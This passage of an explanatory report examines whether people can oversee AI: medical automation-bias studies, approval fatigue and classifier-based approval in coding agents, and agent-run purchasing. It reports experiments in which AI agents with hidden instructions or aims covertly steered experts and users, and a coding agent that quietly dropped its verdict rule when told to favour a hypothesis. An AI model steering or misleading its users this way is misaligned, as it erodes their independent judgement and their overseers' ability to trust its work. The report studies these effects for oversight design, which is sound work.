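Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. A real product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so the study measures how far doctors follow bad advice, not how often it would harm patients. Inexperienced doctors may also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites Taiwanese research in which the most junior readers improved most with AI's help, and warns that they are also the most vulnerable to its errors.

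In that experiment, the AI's quality stayed the same after the first ten images. By contrast, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

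The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block of ten to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they followed wrong advice 42 percent of the time. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen said so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

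Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. This did not help, and in the last block they were right 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. Psychologists call this procedure cognitive forcing. It is one of the most popular remedies for automation bias, because people who have already listened and answered should be harder to mislead.

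Participants' first answers did not get significantly worse over the session, so they could still hear the difference. But their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

With 24 people in each group, the gap between 52 and 65 percent is uncertain. The last block was also unusual because the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. Green also cites earlier experiments in which deciding first improved people's use of an algorithm, so the technique is better described as unproven than useless. Without the first answers, Schlicker and colleagues could not have known that the AI was making people's answers worse.

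Outside the laboratory, doctors have another reason to go along with the software. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that disagreeing with it could make them more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### When a person improves on the software

Some arithmetic explains why good software is so hard to oversee. Suppose it is right with probability *a*. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also spoils a share *f* of its right ones. The overseer makes the result more accurate only if

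(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

To improve on software that is right 60 percent of the time, an overseer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The ratio rises to 9 for software that is right 90 percent of the time and to 99 for software that is right 99 percent of the time. Most people in these experiments corrected less than 60 percent of errors. An overseer who corrected 60 percent would improve on the software only if they spoiled fewer than 7 percent of right answers at 90 percent accuracy, or no more than 0.6 percent at 99 percent accuracy.

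The heart-sound participants failed this test even before the AI deteriorated. In the first block, the AI was 90 percent accurate and they were 81 percent accurate, so they must have rejected at least 9.5 percent of its correct answers, however many errors they caught. In Dratsch's study, the suggestions on the 40 test mammograms were deliberately set to be right 70 percent of the time. The inexperienced radiologists who received them were right about 62 percent of the time, and the very experienced ones about 71 percent, roughly the same as the suggestions alone.

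Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found the same pattern across a much larger body of research. Their 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

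The average combined gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. This is consistent with the inequality above, since a person who outperforms the software has many errors to correct and usually knows enough to recognise them. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though far fewer experiments tested creation.

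In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read ultrasound scans for this narrowing of a heart valve, with and without AI. Their pooled accuracy did not improve significantly with AI. Two of the five did improve, and in general, the more a reader accepted the AI's guidance, the more accurate they became. This supports Bainbridge's complaint about asking people to check machines that outperform them, and it complicates the safety argument for human final decisions.

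The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected date from 2020 to 2023, when many AI systems were weaker. In almost all the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and a person then decided, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of sharing the work.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that arrangement or one in which software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

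Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screening rounds and were 12 percent less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that screening with AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

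This trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory session with 27 or 48 doctors, because it involved real patients and followed them long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. It shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it. But no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone, so the trial does not show that the radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. The result is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that people usually do better with AI than without it. The trial could have succeeded even if the radiologists were as suggestible as those in Dratsch's study, provided the software was right often enough.

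Using the software to direct human attention seems promising. Oversight rules generally require the same sign-off for every case, but the Swedish arrangement assigned one reader to most images and added a second only for those where a second opinion was most likely to matter.

### Skill after the software arrives

Bainbridge warned that people who stop practising a task become worse at taking it back, and a Polish study suggests that this can happen to doctors within months. Four centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent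 of 648 patients after.

That is a fall of about a fifth among 19 experienced doctors. The study did not assign patients or periods at random, so something else may also have changed, such as the doctors' workload or which patients they examined without AI. The fall could reflect either lost skill or a change of habit. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively without one, and might recover quickly after a reminder. Three months is too short to tell whether the decline would continue or level off.

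If it does reflect lost skill, doctors who work with AI for years may be worse at catching its errors than the heart-sound participants were.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The hotline staff had heard the caller, whereas the heart-sound participants had only the recording and a few facts about the patient, and Dratsch's radiologists were looking at the same image that the AI had supposedly assessed. As in Petrov's case, people seem to check software best when they have information that the software lacks. A benefits officer who can telephone the claimant is in a better position to check an algorithm than one who sees only the database fields it uses, however conscientious both are.

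Separate information is not enough for an overseer to improve decisions if the software is much better at the task, because there are then few errors to find and many correct answers to wrongly overturn. It is also not always necessary, since the Swedish radiologists had the same images as their software and still did better with it than without it. But the trial tested whether AI could improve a human service, for which the evidence is now good. Oversight laws are based on the assumption that a human can improve an AI's decisions, and the evidence for that is mostly discouraging, with Allegheny County as the main exception.

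Individual overseers also cannot detect some failures. Suppose an AI's accuracy drops from 96 to 90 percent. A doctor who uses it on ten patients would see one error on average instead of 0.4, and may never learn the true diagnosis. A hospital that reviewed 500 cases with known outcomes would find about 50 errors instead of 20, and would almost certainly notice the change. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor aggregate results for malfunctions, rather than leaving this to doctors under time pressure. This fits Green's view that the important checks are the institution's responsibility. Somebody at the hospital would still need the authority to switch the system off, which Ofqual's advisers lacked.

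## People who direct AI agents, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a system that can act through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Its user may type one instruction and get back the result of a hundred actions they never saw, whereas a radiologist who reads mammograms with AI gets one suggestion per image. The user has to supervise the agent while trying to get their own work done.

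### What an agent does between two messages

Suppose an analyst at the bank needs a monthly list of borrowers who have fallen behind on their loans. She types the request into a coding agent and leaves her desk. The agent passes the request to a language model, which returns an action, such as listing the files in the loans folder. A program carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, which then chooses the next one. The agent opens a file of repayments, writes code to compare each payment with its due date, runs it, gets an error, corrects the code and runs it again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message that the work is finished or a question for the analyst.

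The agent had to decide what "behind" means. A payment due on a Saturday may not arrive until Monday, and the analyst never mentioned weekends. If the agent counts these payments as late, some borrowers will get warning letters they don't deserve, although nobody at the bank chose to send them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has about four exchanges. Each message from the user leads to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude also writes about 2,400 words in response, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

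Claude's median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but the longest stretches have grown. In early October 2025, one in a thousand lasted nearly 25 minutes or more, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users trusting the agent more and giving it harder work.

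### Permission prompts

The traditional safeguard is a permission prompt. Before acting, the agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for a yes or no. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Auto-GPT, one of the first widely used agents, worked this way in 2023, but its users could also approve several actions in advance or let it run without asking.

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that approving so many requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needed to do. They could also turn off all prompts with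 a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously".

Earlier in 2026, users were approving 93 percent of prompts, which Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* treats as an admission that the human check was not working. By August they were approving 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. These rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are routine. If 97 in every 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of them. Judging whether the check works requires knowing whether users refuse the other three.

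Anthropic tested how often people and a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, stop dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports the results on its blog. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

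Fatigue explains only part of this. Mackworth's watchers caught about 84 percent of the double jumps in their first half-hour, whereas these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had time to get tired. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have expected from the start that the agent would be right. Shorter sessions would reduce fatigue but would not fix either of those problems.

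Anthropic responded by letting a software classifier approve Claude Code's actions in place of the user, an option that *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced on 24 March. The option became available to all users on 10 July. In August it became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

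A person could still check every command after the classifier has checked it. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. A person who caught 13.6 percent of those would stop about 16 more, raising the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89 percent to about 90.5 percent. That is a small gain for reading every prompt. But the person might do better on these commands if they know something the classifier does not, such as that a folder the agent wants to delete holds the bank's only copy of its loan records.

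Anthropic, which sells the agent, also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that customers using auto mode complete about 25 percent more proposed code changes. Anthropic designed the test and chose which results to publish, although its commercial interest does not invalidate the test.

Users are much more critical of plans. Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. That is probably partly right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. It may solve the wrong problem, for example, while a single command to list some files gives a user little reason to object. The analyst might well have noticed the weekend problem in a plan that said "flag any payment received after its due date", but she would have been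 much less likely to notice it in a request to run a file of code.

### From approving to stepping in

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one and rely more on monitoring Claude and interrupting it. Anthropic found that, before auto mode existed, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages), compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times.

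Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are watching and have learned when to step in. But experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who find Claude hard to work with may give up long before their 750th session. Users often interrupted for reasons other than catching a mistake. They supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and in another 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

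If an agent takes ten actions per turn, a user who interrupts 9 percent of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. This rate does not measure how many of those actions needed attention, so it cannot establish whether the user steps in often enough. An attentive user whose agent makes few mistakes could interrupt as often as an inattentive user whose agent makes many.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it stopped to get approval or confirmation. This returns some decisions to a person at a useful moment, but only if the model treats something as an open question. For example, an agent that assumes Monday comes after Saturday will not ask about weekends.

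Some users supervise agents more closely when a mistake would have worse consequences. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who keeps three or four sessions running at once and checks in on them when necessary. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review himself before it goes out. He only samples his own work because he can correct it later, whereas a bad review affects somebody else.

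People seem to supervise agents least on the hardest tasks. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its business customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

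### Who makes which decisions

Approvals and interruptions show when people act, but not what they decide. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to measure that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions held by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or Claude.

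On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. This roughly fits the retention claim, in which people choose the goal and the machine carries it out, although Claude still made about 30 percent of the planning decisions.

The measure weights every decision equally. If the analyst chooses the list's title, format, schedule and four other details, while Claude chooses what counts as late and two other things, she has made 70 percent of the decisions, but Claude has made the one that matters most to borrowers. The classifier might also classify the weekend rule as execution, treating it as a detail of the code, or omit it because neither the analyst nor Claude mentioned it.

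It also has to attribute each decision to either the user or Claude. If Claude recommends one of two methods and the user replies "fine, do that", both have, in a sense, decided, and the 70 percent figure could include many choices of this kind.

The analysis left out sessions in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent, such as those another program starts every night. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity. Including them would probably lower the human share of decisions, but not to zero, because somebody had to decide what the nightly job should do.

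Handing over more work was not associated with worse results. The model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's message led to about 5 actions, and an expert's to about 12. Sessions by users of at least intermediate skill ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices. An expert's instruction may settle more of the important questions in advance, so the agent can do more without taking over the expert's decisions. For example, the bank's analyst would have had less to worry about if her instruction had covered weekends.

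### A trial with a hidden coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin secretly varied an AI agent's recommendation to measure what people would have chosen if it had recommended something else, which a transcript cannot show. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, and Herdağdelen was in its fellowship programme. They wanted to test the assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

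Fifty people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, each did one analysis with Claude Code. They had passed a test of the subject, and 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. Their client was an imaginary farming cooperative, and about 40 percent of its members had joined its voluntary advice service. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or close it. It would expand the service if doing so was justified by a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent among members, but it did not define productivity.

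The analysts therefore had to make four choices, and a competent person could defend either option in each.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences |
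| Which farms the estimate covers | Farms that joined | All members |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. For example, if farms that joined grew 6 percent more per hectare but spent 4 percent more to do it, their yield per unit of cost rose by only 1.06 ÷ 1.04 − 1, or about 1.9 percent. Only the 6 percent gain in yield per hectare would clear the board's threshold.

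For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent received its leanings in hidden instructions, which also told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

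On the four analytical choices, they chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They chose an option 14 percent of the time when the agent argued against it and 86 percent of the time when the agent argued for it, a difference of 72 percentage points. Assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72 percent of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

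KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77 percent of the choices, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a side. On 39 percent, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Often the person had not yet formed an opinion for the agent to change. But when people had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time.

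Neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor scepticism about AI reliably protected them, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. The share of people who recommended expanding the service was 17 percentage points higher when the agent favoured expansion. If the agent's leaning had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.069), which misses the usual 5 percent standard. The researchers also found no clear evidence that the agent could get people to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate.

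The agent had already influenced the estimate on which people based their recommendations. A person can reason well from an estimate to a recommendation even when a coin flip has largely determined the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, which tested no prediction fixed in advance, the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The 82 percent figure comes from fewer than 50 people, because it excludes those who recommended a compromise, and it could easily be lower in a repeat of the trial.

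Afterwards, 52 percent of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's views. Participants who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

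This differs slightly from Langer's illusion of control because the participants really could have chosen differently. Leaving the agent out of their reports also doesn't prove that they were unaware of its influence. Analysts normally justify a method by its merits, not by who suggested it, and these participants remembered most of their choices accurately. Some may have found the agent's argument convincing and adopted it, as they might a colleague's. But a manager who read their reports would have seen little sign that the agent had decided anything. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

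### How much weight the trial can bear

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan early stops researchers from adjusting it to suit the data. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which no reasonable change of method would remove, but it is a reason for more caution about borderline results such as the one for the final recommendation.

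A more important limit is that the agent had instructions to take a side. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, and people would then follow it less. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist with firm views on how to measure productivity might have been harder to persuade.

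Ordinary agents have preferences, though. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leanings, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. This consistency could matter more than the agent's influence on any one analyst. When 20 human analysts make these choices independently, their leanings partly cancel out, but if all 20 follow the same agent, they may agree because of it, and their client may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

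Agents are not always so uniform. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each on data that 73 human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code tried 1,058 statistical models, nearly three times as many as Codex, and the methods varied at least as much as the human teams' had. Both agents produced estimates close to the human ones. Much of the difference may be because the cooperative's analysts needed a single answer to each choice, while these agents could try many.

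Alizadeh and colleagues also found that a person can steer the agent. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. The estimates hardly changed, but Claude Code mostly dropped the rule for turning them into a verdict, so a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong.

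The Anthropic trial also has a result in favour of agents. Eleven of the 61 recruits chose to work without AI, and about six of them (55 percent) produced analyses with serious flaws in the method or the code. Only about three of the 50 who used AI (6 percent) did so. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. Because people chose their own group, those who avoided AI may have differed in skill or effort. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap the agent caused, though a real improvement is quite plausible.

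A company could reasonably accept the agent's influence in return for fewer mistakes. Its reviewers would be unlikely to notice the influence, however, because none of the agent's choices is wrong. The influence is not clearly automation bias, since the evidence supported both options. The bigger problem is that the company thinks it is paying for an expert's independent judgement.

The researchers suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first looks weaker, since 60 percent of people who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, classifying heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer also did not help participants. Making the case for each option seems more promising, because participants rarely heard why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner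 suggests putting a standing instruction to do this in the file of directions that a coding agent reads before it starts work.

Other experiments show that AI advisers' influence varies with the setting. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with AI advisers, some of which had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Those advisers shifted people's preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of people still called them helpful. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated no differently after talking to an AI, a human or nobody.

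People giving away money may already know roughly how much they want to give, but many of the analysts had no view on how to weight farms until the agent suggested one. An agent also does the work it advises on, so accepting its suggestion is usually the quickest way to finish.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Each of these experiments lasted a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse over time, because supervising agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them.

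Their argument extends Bainbridge's. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. So people take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan describes, or assuming that code is right because it passed its tests. Like the plant operators, they also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill and up-to-date knowledge they would need to step in.

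Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan after skimming it. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains the next model on it, the model may learn, without anyone intending it, to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. The next user then has even less reason to look closely. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model and found no clear push towards or away from disempowering answers. This suggests that the loop is not inevitable, although they tested chatbot answers, not agents' plans.

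The evidence for lasting damage is too weak to support the argument. Some of it is developers' complaints about babysitting agents, and some concerns people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant, but its doctors were not directing agents. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents, regularly measuring how many errors they catch.

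Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would provide that measurement. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many its reviewers find. With 20 planted errors a month, a reviewer who catches 80 percent would find about 16, while one who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would find about three, so a month would be enough to distinguish them. Employers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff for other purposes.

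Their other proposals change the work itself. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the user reviews one batch instead of 30 separate commands. The agent could also have firm limits on what it may do without approval. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work unaided, and assign checking to people who don't benefit from a quick approval.

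One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. The difference is real, but the experienced users who interrupt Claude more often may already be adapting somewhat. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers, and that no screen design can stop people from getting tired. They also reject the idea that better-trained AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because the training would rely on feedback from the same tired people.

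Anthropic interprets its data on experienced users differently. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". In its later test, people who had to approve every command stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous ones, which supports the criticism of such rules.

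Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer and better-chosen approvals, so the remaining dispute is whether people who mostly let an agent run will still understand its work well enough to know when to step in. Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from programmers, who can run their code to see whether it works, and the company warns that checking an agent may take far more effort in law, medicine or finance. People also need a sign that something is wrong before they step in. The cooperative's analysts could have interrupted at any time, but the agent's calm, reasonable argument gave them no reason to.

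### Agents that spend money

When an agent buys something, it makes a final decision, because its choice commits a person to paying. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested this with real belongings. Claude agents haggled for the participants and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them. They were enthusiastic and said they would pay for a similar service.

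Anthropic also secretly varied which model represented people. Those represented by Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, got objectively better outcomes than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. A person who checked each of Haiku's deals for mistakes might have found none and still have ended up with less than someone whose agent bargained better. Like the cooperative's analysts, that person could tell from the result whether it was acceptable, but not what a different agent would have obtained.

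Finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent of agents' actions in Anthropic's early 2026 sample from its business customers, while software engineering made up nearly half. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit had a lot of autonomy, averaging 7.7 out of 10, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

Checking every $22 purchase is seldom worth a person's time, so it can be sensible to set a spending limit and let the agent make purchases within it without approval. But a limit of $50 per purchase would still allow 40 purchases at $49 each, or $1,960, so the person also needs to limit the total.

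## Is the final decision the last thing people hand over?

A person who gives an agent a spending limit no longer makes the final decision on each purchase, but still decides how much the agent can spend in total. According to the retention claim, people will hand over final decisions after every other part of the work. Whether this person has already handed them over depends on whether the final decision is the choice of each purchase or the choice of the limit.

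### The case for the retention claim

The claim is at its strongest when it rests on four premises:

1. People value making decisions and will resist giving them up.
2. Law and liability need a person who answers for the outcome.
3. People have to set the goals that a decision should serve.
4. One approval costs little beside the work it governs.

If all four are true, an organisation can save a lot by automating the work but very little by automating the approval. Removing human approval would also upset people and create legal trouble, so the organisation would automate that step last.

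Jeremy Foote, who studies online communities, argues for the first premise in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), a collection of expert forecasts. He thinks people are so creative at finding ways to express their agency that he can hardly imagine them giving it up. Experiments on people's desire for control partly support him, but they also suggest that a very small role may satisfy many people.

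On the second premise, *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who warns that without human control it could be unclear who is responsible. Marc Rotenberg, an AI policy specialist, told Pew that new laws would require high standards of human oversight and shut down systems that fell short. But a person or company can be responsible without making the decision. British law will hold a company responsible for how its driverless cars drive, although no person approves each turn. *Does the human still make the decision?* (benjosaur) describes building AI tools for government under legal advice not to delegate decisions to AI. It adds that requiring only that a human be accountable would be less demanding, because an official could let the software decide and agree to take the blame.

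Economists have argued for the third premise. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) predicts that as AI makes prediction cheaper, human skill at prediction will lose value and human judgement will gain it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, say people exercise judgement when nobody can write the goal as code. For example, software can estimate that a bakery has a 3 percent chance of default, but the bank has to decide how much risk it will accept to keep the bakery on the high street.

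Both works qualify the premise. According to the 2016 article, people will recast some judgement tasks as predictions. For example, a bank could train software on its past approvals to predict which risks it would accept. Agrawal and colleagues also show that people will delegate some decisions even when human input would improve them.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closest to the fourth premise. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed a "leash" that would make an AI system ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, but let it do everything else unaided. If an agent did work that would take a person 40 hours, half an hour spent approving the result would be equal to only 1.25 percent of that time.

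Schulman, however, wanted the person to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just click to approve it. The system might have to teach them the background and quiz them, which could take days for a complicated plan. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for quick approvals, where people are also least likely to catch a mistake.

### A forecast from 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 people who responded, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes.

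Pew calls the exercise nonscientific because it invited people from its own database and reported the views of those who replied. A margin of error therefore can't be calculated for the results, though it would be about four percentage points for a random sample of 540.

The 56 percent did not necessarily reject the claim that people will keep the final decision either. Several of them worried less about machines than about the machines' owners. J. Nathan Matias, who leads a research group on technology and citizens at Cornell University, thought society would be asking "which humans are in control". Someone could share that worry and still expect a human to make every final decision, but for a company rather than its customers.

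Melissa Michelson, a political scientist, was the most direct in predicting that humans would keep ultimate control while AI made recommendations. She also thought automation would reach only the edges of daily life by 2035, which is hard to reconcile with the driverless taxis that already carry paying passengers in several cities. Chris Labash, who teaches communication, expected people to hand over many important decisions but to keep "the decision of what decisions to offload". His forecast has held up better, partly because it is much harder to disprove.

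### Decisions that machines took over first

Card payments are a counterexample to the claim that people hand over the final decision last, because software makes the decision while people still do the work that follows. When a shopper pays by card, the bank's software estimates the risk of fraud and accepts or blocks the payment within seconds. If it blocks a genuine payment, the shopper may have to ring the bank, where a member of staff checks who is calling and lifts the block.

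A bank could not afford to have people make these decisions. If it handled ten million card payments a day and an employee needed ten seconds to judge each one, the work would take almost 28,000 hours a day, or about 3,500 people on eight-hour shifts. Every shopper would also have to wait at the till. The fourth premise fails because human approval would take longer than the payment.

Share trading is similar. People choose the strategy and set limits on losses, but trading software can place orders faster than anyone could approve them. In Conn's article, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says AI makes over 85 percent of stock trades, though he made the remark in passing in 2017 and the figure depends heavily on what counts as AI. If the software is faulty, people may notice too late. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders, and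 the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

In food-delivery apps, software makes most of the decisions and people carry them out. The software chooses which courier to offer an order to, calculates the pay and suggests a route. It can match thousands of orders with couriers by calculation, but carrying a hot meal upstairs still usually takes a person. Companies automated the decisions because that was cheaper than automating the delivery.

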